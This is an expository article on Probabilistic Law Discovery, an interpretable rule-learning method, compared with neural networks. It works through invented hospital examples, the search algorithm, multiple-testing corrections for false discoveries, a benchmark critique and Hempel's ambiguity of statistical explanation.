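# Interpretable rule learning compared with neural networks: probabilistic laws, expert knowledge and analysis of the learned rules

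## Rules, neural networks and two meanings of explanation

Rule learning is a family of machine-learning methods that extract if-then statements from data and use them for prediction. From a set of hospital records, such a method might produce the rule "if a patient has had an earlier admission and lives alone, then the patient will be readmitted", along with the share of past patients for whom it came true. A neural network can predict readmission from the same records, but training produces a list of numerical weights that hardly anyone can read directly. Research on rules has continued alongside the success of neural networks in large part because people can read the rules.

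Probabilistic Law Discovery (PLD) is a rule-learning method from Novosibirsk, Russia. In *Machine Learning with Probabilistic Law Discovery*, Demin and Ponomaryov (2022) recommend it for fields such as medicine, information security and automated control, where somebody may have to justify a decision. They claim that people can read the model, experts can add their own knowledge, and anyone can analyse and reuse the learned rules. They contrast PLD with black boxes, which are models whose parameters do not show why they produced a particular output.

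### From Discovery to PLD

PLD descends from Discovery, a program by the Novosibirsk mathematician Evgenii Vityaev and several collaborators. The program goes back at least to 1993, since *Probability, logic learning synthesis* cites a paper from that year by Vityaev and A. A. Moskvitin with Discovery in its title. The theory is older, as *Symbolic Methodology in Numeric Data Mining*, by Kovalerchuk, Vityaev and Yusupov, cites papers by Vityaev from 1976 onwards.

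The word "law" comes from the original aim of simulating the discovery of scientific laws from chemical and physical data. Kovalerchuk and colleagues contrast black-box models with the laws of physics, which last longer and apply more widely. In *Discovery of Empirical Theories Based on the Measurement Theory*, Vityaev and Kovalerchuk (2004) write that a "law-like" rule, like a law of nature, should be general, simple and maximally refutable, with a minimum number of parameters. A probabilistic law in PLD is roughly a rule with a higher probability on the available data than every shorter version of itself. This definition is weaker than the name "law" suggests, because it does not guarantee that the rule will hold in another hospital.

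Vityaev's group also wanted rules about relations between objects, which are hard to express in a plain table of properties. Kovalerchuk and colleagues give the example of a company looking for likely holders of a corporate credit card. One table lists each person's age, sex and number of subordinates, and another lists who is a colleague of whom. A method that uses only the first table can find that people with 100 or more subordinates hold cards, but it would need both tables to find that colleagues of cardholders hold cards too. Vityaev and Kovalerchuk (2008) describe Discovery as able to analyse any hypothesis in first-order logic, the standard formal language of objects, properties and relations.

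Demin turned this programme into a concrete method in a thesis at the Ershov Institute of Informatics Systems, with Vityaev as one of two supervisors. In the Russian summary, *Логико-вероятностный метод извлечения знаний и его применение в задачах прогнозирования и управления* (2008), Demin writes that the relational approach had settled the theoretical and philosophical questions, but that nobody had yet formulated it as a method fit for implementation. The second claim is odd given the 1993 program, but the thesis lists a 2007 talk on a "universal version" of Discovery, so Demin may have meant that a general method was missing. The summary already contains the definition of a probabilistic law that PLD uses, and Demin's software kept the name Discovery.

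PLD and Discovery now belong to closely related lines of work. Demin and Ponomaryov write about PLD, and a journal version of their paper (2023) repeats the 2022 claims. Vityaev's group continues with Discovery. *The Task-Based Approach* (Nechesov, Vityaev and colleagues, 2025) presents Discovery as one component of trustworthy AI and uses essentially the same definition of a law.

### Predicates, rules and a hospital table

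A predicate is a yes-or-no property of an object, such as "lives alone", that a computer can work out from the data. Demin and Ponomaryov also require that the time needed to compute it grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the dataset. Somebody has to choose the predicates before learning starts. A column with several categories, such as the ward, becomes one predicate per category. A number becomes one or more predicates using cut-offs, such as "above the median", which loses information. For example, once "number of medicines" has become "five or more medicines", the method can't distinguish a patient on five from a patient on fifteen.

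A rule has the form

P₁(x), …, Pₙ(x) → R(x)

where x stands for any object in the data. The predicates to the left of the arrow are the premise and the one on the right is the conclusion. Coverage is the number of objects that satisfy the premise. The rule's probability is the share of those objects that also satisfy the conclusion:

probability = (objects satisfying the premise and the conclusion) ÷ (objects satisfying the premise)

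Demin and Ponomaryov define it more generally, allowing any probability measure over the objects, but in practice they count objects. They call coverage "confidence", which is confusing because much of the data-mining literature uses that word for the rule's probability, and they also use it for a threshold of statistical significance.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 past patients, described by four predicates: A (earlier admission), L (lives alone), M (takes five or more medicines) and R (readmitted). The patients fall into four groups.

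| Group | Patients | Readmitted | Share | Patients with M | Readmitted with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and L | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 50 | 30 |
| A without L | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| L without A | 300 | 40 | 0.13 | 150 | 20 |
| Neither | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 200 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 500 | 100 |

M holds for half of every group and half of the readmissions in each, so it is irrelevant to readmission. Adding up the groups gives the coverage and probability of any rule about R. The rule with an empty premise (∅) applies to everybody, and its probability is the overall readmission rate.

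| Rule | Coverage | Readmitted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ → R | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| A → R | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| L → R | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
| M → R | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| A, L → R | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| A, M → R | 150 | 60 | 0.40 |
| A, L, M → R | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

A sub-rule of a rule has the same conclusion but fewer premise predicates, so A → R is a sub-rule of A, L → R. Adding predicates to a rule produces a refinement. Refining A → R with L raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.60 and cuts the coverage from 300 patients to 100. Refining again with M makes the rule worse, because it adds another condition to read and halves the coverage without changing the probability.

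Coverage matters because a rule's probability can be based on very few examples. Demin and Ponomaryov imagine a dataset with a single cheap product, which is in high demand. The rule "cheap product → high demand" then has probability 1 and coverage 1, but is useless for predicting the demand for a new product.

The 40 covered patients who were not readmitted do not refute a rule with probability 0.60, and the rule does not show what causes readmission. Living alone may lead to readmission, or it may be associated with another factor missing from the table, such as age.

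The table also shows that how much L matters depends on A. Among patients with an earlier admission, those who live alone have twice the readmission rate of the others (0.60 against 0.30). Among patients without one, the difference is small (0.13 against 0.10). The rule A, L → R captures the high-risk combination directly, using two predicates and a number.

### What a neural network stores

Nikita or any other nurse could check that rule by hand, but a neural network fitted to the same table doesn't provide a written rule like this.

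Suppose Nikita, a ward nurse at the invented hospital, opens the network's file to find out why the network classified a patient as high-risk. The file contains only weights.

*Сравнение системы «Discovery» с базовыми алгоритмами* (Firsov, 2014) compares Discovery with the algorithms built into Microsoft's SQL Server and describes how those weights come about. A network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. The input layer receives the patient's data, one or more hidden layers compute intermediate values, and the output neuron produces a number between 0 and 1.

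Training starts from random weights, usually between −1 and 1. The network makes a prediction for each training record, and the algorithm compares it with the actual outcome. For an output neuron, the error term in Firsov's account is O(1 − O)(T − O), where O is the output and T the correct answer. Suppose a patient who was readmitted (T = 1) gets an output of 0.30. The error term is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.147. If a hidden neuron sent 0.8 to the output neuron, and the learning rate (a number that sets the size of each step) is 0.5, the weight of the connection between them rises by 0.5 × 0.147 × 0.8, or about 0.06. The algorithm also passes the error back to the hidden neurons and adjusts their weights. It repeats this over the records until the predictions are accurate enough, the weights barely change or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

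A finished weight is therefore the sum of many small corrections from different patients, and its effect depends on the other weights. A network for the hospital table with three inputs (A, L and M), two hidden neurons and one output has eight connection weights, or eleven numbers if each hidden and output neuron also has the usual constant term. Swapping the two hidden neurons changes the list of numbers but leaves every prediction the same. So does reversing the sign of every number going into and out of a hidden neuron, if its activation function is tanh, which Microsoft's algorithm uses for hidden neurons. Together, these changes give eight different lists of numbers that produce the same predictions. No single number in such a list can represent "earlier admission matters more when the patient lives alone", even if the network as a whole reproduces that pattern perfectly.

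A model can be readable even if it consists of numbers. Firsov points out that a network without hidden neurons is just logistic regression, an old statistical model with one weight per input. Nikita could read those weights. For example, a positive weight on A means that an earlier admission raises the predicted risk. But the model would give living alone the same weight whatever the patient's history, so it could not match all four groups in the table exactly. Hidden neurons make the better fit possible, but they also make the weights hard to read.

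### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

In most writing on interpretable machine learning, a post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. Suppose the network gives a patient a risk of 0.58. A second program might run the network on altered copies of the patient's record, measure how the output changes and report that the earlier admission counted most. Nikita can read the second program's reason, but it may describe the network badly. Demin and Ponomaryov mean this kind of explanation when they write that random forests, which combine many partly randomised decision trees, need additional mechanisms for explaining their outputs.

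Demin and Ponomaryov use "post-hoc analysis" differently, to mean studying a finished set of laws as data. They also call this "meta-analysis", but "analysis of laws" is less likely to cause confusion. For example, someone might read every law about readmission, notice that none contains M, and ask whether the hospital needs to record M for this purpose. This kind of analysis doesn't explain any individual patient's prediction, and it doesn't need a second model to make the first one readable.

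A post-hoc explanation fails when it misdescribes the model. An analysis of laws avoids that error because it examines the model itself, but the analyst can still mistake a feature of the dataset or of the search for a fact about patients. For example, PLD's search does not in general find every law, so M may be missing from the list because it is irrelevant, as it is here by construction, or because the search stopped before reaching a longer rule in which M matters.

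Researchers can also do both by extracting rules from a trained network and studying them. The analysis is only as good as the match between the extracted rules and the network. Kovalerchuk and colleagues include such rules in one of their comparisons.

### The three claims

Demin and Ponomaryov list readability first. They call probabilistic laws "explicit and human readable" and models made of them "inherently interpretable". Their main comparison here is with random forests. Like a random forest, PLD bases its decisions on many rules at once, but it avoids the randomness in construction and the complicated ways of combining predictions that they blame for making forests hard to interpret. How readable the rules are depends heavily on the predicates. A, L → R is clear because "lives alone" is clear, while a rule made of obscure laboratory codes would be just as explicit but much less useful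 on a ward. Nechesov and colleagues concede something similar when they say that a person has to understand the vocabulary in which the system describes its subject.

Demin and Ponomaryov say that a specialist can write a rule and add it directly to the model, "in contrast to black-box models". A certain rule has probability 1, for example that a patient who died in hospital will not be readmitted. An uncertain rule has a lower probability, which might come from a doctor's estimate that 70 per cent of patients with some rare condition are readmitted. PLD then uses these rules together with the learned laws to make predictions. The paper covers this in three sentences and gives no worked example.

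They argue that a set of laws can be analysed and reused because it amounts to an explicit algorithm for making decisions. Other people can apply the laws to a new dataset, or search them for strongly correlated features, features an object must have to belong to a given class, and symmetries. Symmetries matter mostly in robotics, where a machine with many similar joints can learn faster if it does not have to learn each one separately.

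Demin and Ponomaryov base their case for all three advantages on the form of the rules. Their paper reports no new experiments and refers to earlier benchmarks in medicine, finance, bioinformatics and robot control. Where they compare rules with black boxes, they also need a separate argument that neural networks lack the useful properties that rules have.

The authors recommend PLD for tasks that require explainable decisions, and as an alternative to common methods when the data consist mostly of yes-or-no or categorical features. They advise against it when nobody needs an explanation and the data have very many features or many continuous ones, as images, audio and video do. The hospital table has only three inputs, all yes-or-no, so it suits PLD about as well as any data could.

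## How probabilistic laws are found in data

Demin and Ponomaryov define a probabilistic law as a rule whose probability is above zero and higher than that of each of its sub-rules. Every predicate in the premise must therefore raise the probability.

The predicates A, L and M of the hospital table allow eight premises, few enough to check by hand.

| Rule | Probability | Highest probability among its sub-rules | Law? |
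|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ → R | 0.20 | (no sub-rules) | yes |
| A → R | 0.40 | 0.20 | yes |
| L → R | 0.25 | 0.20 | yes |
| M → R | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| A, L → R | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes |
| A, M → R | 0.40 | 0.40 | no |
| L, M → R | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
| A, L, M → R | 0.60 | 0.60 | no |

No rule containing M is a law, because adding M does not change the probability. A law does not need a high probability. L → R is a law even though three quarters of the patients who lived alone stayed out of hospital.

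Adding the negative predicates "no earlier admission" and "lives with others" produces no new laws about R, since both are associated with fewer readmissions. They do produce laws about the opposite conclusion, no readmission. For example, 90 per cent of the patients with neither A nor L were not readmitted, a higher share than for either negative predicate alone. But there is no law specific to patients who have A and live with others. Their readmission rate is 0.30, and the shorter rule A → R already has 0.40, so any prediction for them has to come from a law about a broader group.

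Researchers in pattern mining, the search for regularities in large tables, use the same condition under another name. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, call a rule "productive" if its probability is higher than that of every sub-rule. In their medical example, if a group of genes causes a disease, an unproductive rule that adds an unrelated gene to the group will also predict the disease. A clinic that relied on the longer rule might offer preventive care only to people who also have the unrelated gene.

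The condition compares a rule only with its own sub-rules, so it can't rule out an outside explanation such as age. Hämäläinen and Webb call a rule "specious" if the connection disappears once such a factor is taken into account, and they treat this as a separate problem with its own tests. *Brain Principles Programming* (2022), from Vityaev's group, calls a rule that meets the law condition a "probabilistic causal relationship", but meeting the condition isn't enough to establish causation.

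Vityaev (2017), in *Semantic Probabilistic Inference of Predictions*, arranges laws into chains in which each law refines the previous one and has a strictly higher probability. For example, A → R may be followed by A, L → R, which adds the condition L. Vityaev proves that the complete set of laws predicts any fact with at least as high an estimated probability as any other logic program that starts from the same data. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, whereas a program working from a sample has only estimates of them and usually only some of the laws.

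### The search

To turn a numerical feature into predicates, Demin and Ponomaryov suggest splitting its values at the median and then splitting each half at its own median. The user picks a conclusion, here R, and a number d called the base enumeration depth.

In the first phase, the program builds every rule with up to d predicates in its premise, so it finds every law of size d or less. It starts from ∅ → R and refines rules by adding one predicate at a time, whether or not the rules are laws. In the second phase, it refines only the laws, in the same way, and keeps a refinement only if it is also a law. It stops when a round produces no new laws or when the premises reach a maximum size set by the user.

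With d = 1, the search of the hospital table goes like this:

1. The program computes the probability of ∅ → R, which is 0.20.
2. It adds one predicate and gets A → R (0.40), L → R (0.25) and M → R (0.20). The first two are laws.
3. It refines those two and gets A, L → R (0.60), A, M → R (0.40) and L, M → R (0.25). Only the first is a law.
4. It refines A, L → R with M, gets 0.60 again and stops.

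The program has now looked at all eight rules, so the second phase saved no work here. It saves work when there are more predicates. With 50 predicates, there are 19,600 premises of size three, but if 30 laws of size two survive the first phase, the program has to consider at most 30 × 48 = 1,440 of them.

The program stores the rules in a derivation graph, where edges connect each rule to its refinements. The graph lets the program compute the statistics for A, L → R only once, even though this rule refines both A → R and L → R. The program can also keep a list of the patients each rule covers. To refine A → R with L, it then checks only the 300 patients with an earlier admission instead of all 1,000. The lists take up memory, which can become a problem.

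To decide whether a new rule is a law, the program looks up its sub-rules in the graph, starting with those one predicate shorter. If any sub-rule has a probability equal to or higher than the new rule's, the new rule is not a law. Demin and Ponomaryov reverse this inequality in their description of the procedure, so following it literally would reject every law with a non-empty premise. If a sub-rule is missing from the graph, the program creates it and computes its statistics. It then repeats the procedure for the shorter sub-rules.

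A rule with k predicates has 2ᵏ − 1 sub-rules, and checking only the longest ones takes less computation. Firsov describes a version of Discovery that does this, but it can accept rules that aren't laws. Suppose X, Y, Z → R has probability 0.60, and its three sub-rules with two predicates have 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. The rule passes the check, even though Z → R could have a probability of 0.85 if most objects with Z have neither X nor Y.

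Users can also set thresholds to keep the search small. The program can drop laws with a low probability, laws that fail a significance test, and refinements that raise the probability by less than a set minimum, which can differ from level to level. Because of the order of the search, a probability threshold can also exclude laws that meet it. With d = 1 and a probability threshold of 0.50, the program would drop both A → R and L → R and never reach A, L → R, which has a probability of 0.60.

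Demin and Ponomaryov recommend first running the search with all thresholds at zero, then raising them if it produces too many rules. Alternatively, the user can choose the settings that predict best on a small held-out part of the training data. They acknowledge that the time and memory a search will take are hard to predict, and suggest that a future version could keep a limited number of the most promising rules at each level.

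### Cost and missed laws

The computation required for the first phase grows roughly as Nᵈ, where N is the number of predicates. With 100 predicates, there are 4,950 premises of size two and 161,700 of size three. With 1,000 predicates, there are about 166 million premises of size three.

A better algorithm probably couldn't avoid the problem entirely. Demin and Ponomaryov cite a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether the data contain a rule with probability 1 and at most k predicates in its premise. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly on every large input. The number of shortest rules with probability 1 can also grow exponentially, and then even printing them would take too long. These are worst cases, and real tables may be easier. Vityaev reports from experience that an average personal computer can find the set of laws. That is plausible for tables with a few dozen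 predicates, but hardly for the very wide tables that Demin and Ponomaryov advise against.

Numerical features make N larger. Ten yes-or-no features give 120 premises of size three, if we ignore negations. Ten measurements, each divided into eight ranges, give 80 predicates and 82,160 such premises. Demin and Ponomaryov propose choosing the ranges during the search. The program would first try "above the median" and "below the median", and split a range further only once it had become part of a premise. This would avoid many useless predicates, but it could fail for a measurement such as blood potassium, which is dangerous when either very high or very low. If neither half of the range raised the probability, the program would not split either half further.

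The same thing can happen with two predicates that matter only in combination. Suppose two medicines, S and T, have the same effect, so a patient should take exactly one of them. Taking both is an overdose, and taking neither leaves the illness untreated.

| Medicines | Patients | Readmitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| S only | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| T only | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
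| Neither | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

The overall readmission rate is 120 out of 400, or 0.30. The rate is also 0.30 among patients who take S (60 out of 200) and among those who take T. So S → R and T → R are not laws, but S, T → R is a law with probability 0.50. Logicians call this an exclusive-or pattern, because the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions is true.

With d = 1, the program finds no laws of size one and stops. With d = 2, it tries every pair and finds S, T → R. A similar pattern of three medicines would need d = 3, and larger patterns would need a larger d, with more computation each time. The problem can also occur later in the search. Demin and Ponomaryov describe a law with four predicates where adding a fifth lowers the probability, and adding a sixth then raises it above that of all the shorter rules. Because the program discards the rule with five predicates,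 it never tests the one with six.

How much this matters depends on how common such patterns are. Vityaev's theory allows a step in a chain to add several predicates at once, so the limit of one comes from the algorithm. Firsov defends this limit by saying that experiments show it is "extremely rare" for two predicates to produce a law together when neither does alone, but he gives no counts. Perfect cancellation, as in the medicine table, is probably rare. Cases where each predicate helps a little alone and a lot in combination are harder to dismiss, because a minimum-gain threshold can reject the first predicate when its gain is too small.

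### False discoveries

In a real sample, the measured effect of an irrelevant predicate such as M would almost never be exactly zero. Among the patients covered by A, L → R, those who take many medicines might have a readmission rate of 0.62 and the others 0.58. The rule A, L, M → R would then satisfy the definition of a law by chance.

Webb (2006) estimates in *Discovering significant rules* that almost half of all useless refinements raise the probability this way, because chance is as likely to raise it as to lower it. If the hospital had 48 irrelevant predicates, about 24 of them would appear to improve A, L → R, and the program could then refine each of those 24 rules further. Such rules are a bigger problem when people are supposed to read them than when the method only predicts. Firsov writes that a specialist who sees random features in the rules will call the predictions fortune-telling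 from coffee grounds, and will be partly right.

A significance test removes most of these rules. Firsov's version of Discovery uses Fisher's exact test, which Hämäläinen and Webb also recommend as a safe choice. To test whether L improves A → R, take the 300 patients with an earlier admission. They account for 120 readmissions, and 100 of them live alone. If living alone made no difference, we would expect about 40 of the readmissions to fall among those 100 patients, but there are 60. The probability of getting 60 or more by chance is

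p = Σ C(100, j) × C(200, 120 − j) ÷ C(300, 120), summed over j from 60 to 100

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This comes to about 0.0000006. For L → R, compared with the overall rate, the same test gives about 0.0009. Both are far below 0.05, the usual cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.05, a useless rule has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing. That may be acceptable for one rule, but a search tests thousands. We would expect about two of the 48 irrelevant refinements of A, L → R to pass. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that among 10,000 useless patterns, up to 500 would pass.

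Webb tested rule-mining software on 100 datasets of pure noise, each with 10,000 records and 100 unrelated yes-or-no variables. The software searched each dataset for the 1,000 best rules. When the only requirement was that rules be productive, which is also the definition of a law, it found 1,000 rules in every dataset. Adding a significance test at 0.05 did not change the number. Some rules had probabilities above 0.60 in the data, although the true value was always 0.50.

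### Corrections for many tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of rules the search could have tested. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 per cent. In Webb's experiment, it eliminated all the rules found in the noise.

The correction also removes real laws. Suppose the hospital has 50 predicates, including A and L. The table shows what happens to the two laws as the search gets wider.

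| Search | Possible rules | Cut-off | L → R (p ≈ 0.0009) | A, L → R (p ≈ 0.0000006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | passes | passes |
| Up to two predicates | 1,275 | 0.00004 | fails | passes |
| Up to five predicates | 2,369,935 | 0.00000002 | fails | fails |

The evidence for A, L → R is the same in each row. It becomes less convincing only because a wider search is more likely to find an equally strong rule by chance.

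Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, reduces this loss by using different cut-offs for different parts of the search. In the version Hämäläinen and Webb describe, each rule size gets an equal share of the 5 per cent, which is then split among the rules of that size. In a search up to five predicates, rules of size two would get a cut-off of 0.05 ÷ (5 × 1,225), or about 0.000008, and A, L → R would pass again. The drawback is a stricter cut-off for long rules, which are far more numerous, but this suits PLD because it prefers short laws.

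Another way to save statistical power is to leave out rules that could never pass. A rule that covers very few objects can't reach a tiny p-value even if all of them satisfy the conclusion, so it can't produce a false discovery and the correction doesn't need to count it. Hämäläinen and Webb give the example of 20 records in which the premise holds for 10 and the conclusion for 4. The lowest possible p-value is 0.043, so the rule could pass if it were the only one tested, but not if a second test lowered the cut-off to 0.025.

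A researcher who can tolerate a few mistakes can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted rules that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × 0.05 ÷ m, where m is the number of tests. It accepts every rule up to the last one that meets its cut-off. With 1,275 tests, the cut-off for the tenth-smallest p-value is about 0.0004, ten times the Bonferroni cut-off. The method assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. Rules with overlapping premises might not meet this condition, but the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli method does not require it.

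Overlap also makes the Bonferroni correction too strict, because testing two nearly identical rules carries hardly more risk of a false positive than testing one. Permutation methods account for this overlap. They shuffle the outcomes among the patients, which breaks any real connection between rules and outcomes, then repeat the search and record the smallest p-value. Many shuffles show how small a p-value luck alone can produce in this dataset. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) calls permutation the most powerful correction for association rules, but also the most computationally demanding. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) and *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) both try to reduce the computation required.

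Permutation testing doesn't quite fit the definition of a law, though. Shuffling the outcomes tests whether A and L together are related to readmission. To test whether L adds anything to A, you would have to break the connection between L and readmission while keeping the one between A and readmission. Testing whether A adds anything to L requires the reverse, and Webb points out that no single shuffle can do both.

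Webb's alternative is to search for rules in one half of the data and test them on the other. The correction then has to cover only the rules found in the first half, however large the search was. Webb compared this hold-out method with Bonferroni on ten real datasets. One of them contained 3,177 gene sequences, and the number of rules that survived depended heavily on the method.

| Maximum premise size | Productive rules | Pass at 0.05 | Pass with Bonferroni | Pass with hold-out |
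|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,045 | 394 | 62 | 70 |
| 3 | 4,524 | 1,894 | 120 | 145 |
| 4 | 5,399 | 2,241 | 92 | 148 |
| 5 | 5,465 | 2,251 | 75 | 148 |

With premises of up to five predicates, fewer than 3 per cent of the productive rules survived either correction, and nobody knows how many of the rest were real. The Bonferroni column falls from 120 to 75 as the search gets wider, while the hold-out column stays almost level. But hold-out testing has less data for each stage, and in another of Webb's experiments, on artificial data with 40 true rules, it found only 32, while Bonferroni found all 40. Neither method accepted any false rules.

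Hold-out testing remains common. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier performs unusually, searches for these groups in one part of the data and tests them on the other with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. *DiSARM* (2026), which uses large language models to find surprising association rules, added a validation step with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction after many of its top-ranked rules failed on new data in early experiments.

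Demin and Ponomaryov include a significance threshold in PLD but do not describe a correction for the number of rules tested. A user could add one without changing the rest of the method, and hold-out testing would be the easiest to add because it happens after the search. Without a correction, a long list of PLD laws from a table with many predicates probably includes a fair number that arose by chance, and the longest laws are the most suspect.

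### Firsov's comparison

Firsov's 2014 study compared Discovery with Microsoft's association rules, decision trees and neural network. The study came from the group behind the method, and Firsov thanks Vityaev for supervising it. Firsov says that some of the test tables were designed so that Discovery should, in theory, do better.

The first table has three yes-or-no columns, F₁, F₂ and F₃, with all eight combinations equally common. The target P is 1 only when all three columns are 1. Firsov then added up to five columns of random values unrelated to P. Discovery found the same four rules each time: P is 1 if all three columns are 1, P is 0 if F₁ is 0, P is 0 if F₂ is 0, and P is 0 if F₃ is 0.

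Microsoft's association-rule algorithm keeps every rule that is frequent and probable enough, even if a shorter one does just as well. It found 20 rules with probability 1 in the original table, and the number tripled with each random column added, reaching 4,860. The algorithm's accuracy on 256 rows fell sharply, while Discovery's stayed at 100 per cent.

| Random columns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
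|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association rules | 100% | 87.5% | 69.5% | 45.7% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Discovery | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The experiment shows clearly why irrelevant predicates should stay out of rules, but it is weaker evidence for Discovery in particular. P is 0 in seven rows out of eight, so a program that always answered 0 would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. The Microsoft program's accuracy of 19.5 per cent suggests that it had a serious fault in how it chose between its rules, as well as too many of them. More rows didn't help much, as accuracy with five random columns was still only 24.4 per cent on 4,096 rows. A program that kept only productive rules, like the one Webb used eight years earlier, would also have avoided the redundant ones.

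For the comparison with trees and the neural network, Firsov used a table of 197 rows and five main columns, in which P is 1 whenever two neighbouring columns are both 1. The test table was four copies of the same rows. Firsov deducted three points for each missed 1 and one point for each false alarm, from a maximum of 1,172. Firsov also flipped a percentage of the cells at random to simulate noise.

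| Noise | Discovery | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| 2% | 70 | 162 | 203 |
| 4% | 136 | 134 | 238 |
| 6% | 190 | 255 | 354 |

Lower values are better. Discovery did clearly better than the neural network whenever there was noise, but the two tied on clean data, and the tree was slightly ahead of Discovery at 4 per cent noise. Firsov's conclusion that Discovery did better than both in every case is therefore not quite true. Firsov had also loosened Discovery's Fisher cut-off from 0.05 in the first experiment to 0.13 in this one.

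Firsov also used two real datasets, dividing each into 20 parts and testing on each part after training on the rest. The first, German Credit, contains 1,000 loan applicants. The penalty is five points for wrongly calling an applicant low-risk and one point for wrongly calling one high-risk. Discovery's total penalty was 700, the tree's 724 and the network's 936. On this measure, none of the three programs did better than refusing every applicant. The maximum penalty of 2,200 implies that there were 700 good applicants and 300 bad ones, so refusing them all would also give a penalty of 700.

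The second dataset, Magic, has 19,020 telescope records, each with ten measurements. The tree made the fewest errors (17.5 per cent), followed by Discovery (19.4 per cent), then the neural network and association rules (both 20.8 per cent). Firsov tuned Discovery's settings for this test but left the tree and the network on their defaults, so Discovery's lead over the network is hard to interpret. The network also came from a database product of that period, which makes it a poor guide to the accuracy of networks today.

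## How overlapping rules produce one prediction

A search usually finds many laws, and several may apply to the same patient. Suppose Vera has had an earlier admission and lives with others. The law A → R applies to her and gives a probability of 0.40 that she will be readmitted. If the search also covers negative predicates, the law ¬L → ¬R (¬ means "not") applies too, and it gives a probability of 0.83 that she will not be readmitted. The program has to turn these two laws into one prediction.

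### PLD's choice of the most probable law

Demin and Ponomaryov give every class its own predicate, so the program learns separate laws for "readmitted" and "not readmitted". It classifies a new patient in four steps:

1. It collects the laws whose premises the patient satisfies.
2. It picks the law with the highest probability.
3. It predicts that law's conclusion and reports the law's probability as the probability of the prediction.
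4. If several laws share the highest probability, it makes no prediction.

Every patient satisfies the empty premise, so if these steps were followed literally, ∅ → ¬R (0.80) would beat A, L → R (0.60), and the program would predict no readmission for a group in which most patients return. But Demin and Ponomaryov introduce the empty-premise law to avoid failure when an object satisfies no other premise, so it makes sense to use it only then.

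The fourth step would also make the program abstain when the tied laws agree. In Firsov's first experiment, Discovery's three laws for P = 0 all had probability 1, and at least two of them applied to half of the rows. Discovery still labelled every row correctly, so in practice it presumably abstains only when the tied laws disagree.

With the empty premise as a fallback, PLD treats the four groups of patients like this:

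| Patient | Winning law | Stated probability | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and L | A, L → R | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A without L (Vera) | ¬L → ¬R | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| L without A | ¬A → ¬R | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Neither | ¬A, ¬L → ¬R | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The predicted class is the more common one in every row, but Vera's probability is clearly wrong, because only 140 of the 200 patients like her stayed out of hospital. The winning law describes all 600 patients who live with others, and two thirds of them had no earlier admission. Once that law wins, Vera's earlier admission has no effect on her prediction.

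PLD can also predict the wrong class. Suppose the hospital had seen only 20 patients like Vera and 12 of them had returned, with the other groups unchanged. A → R would then have a probability of 0.60 and ¬L → ¬R a probability of 0.88, so PLD would predict no readmission for Vera, although 60 per cent of patients like her returned.

The problem arises partly because the procedure compares probabilities for outcomes that are not equally common. In the original table, an earlier admission doubles the chance of readmission, from 0.20 to 0.40. Living with others raises the chance of staying out of hospital only from 0.80 to 0.83. The procedure still chooses the second law, because staying out of hospital was likely to begin with.

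Demin and Ponomaryov say that PLD makes decisions with an "ensemble" of laws, but in classification a single law decides and the others only compete with it. (For numerical targets, they also suggest averaging the ranges that several laws predict.) This helps readability in classification, since Nikita has only one rule to check. But A → R and L → R do not decide the prediction for any patient in the table, although someone who read them in the list of laws could easily believe they do.

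### Hempel's ambiguity

Philosophers of science knew about conflicts like Vera's long before PLD. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) discusses John Jones, a patient who gets penicillin for a streptococcus infection. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones is almost certain to recover quickly. But Jones also belongs to the class made up of himself and the few penicillin patients who did not recover quickly. Almost nobody in that class recovers quickly, so by the same reasoning Jones is almost certain not to.

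All the premises are true, but the two conclusions conflict. Hempel calls this the ambiguity of statistical explanation and points out that it affects predictions in the same way. Strict laws do not have this problem. If all sodium salts turn a flame yellow, then no sodium salt can belong to a class whose members never do.

The class in the penicillin example is contrived, but ordinary classes produce the same conflict. Hempel offers a second version that describes Jones by age, height, blood pressure and so on. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's ambiguity*, imagines that most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not, and asks about a Texan philosopher.

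*Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (Hempel, 1968) uses a medical case much like Vera's. Jones has caught the malaria parasite, and 90 per cent of people who catch it develop malaria. He has also inherited the sickle-cell gene from one parent, and 95 per cent of people with that gene do not develop malaria. To choose between these figures, we have to look at people who have both the parasite and the gene. If 95 per cent of them do not develop malaria, the gene explains why Jones did not develop it, and the general figure for infected people is irrelevant to him.

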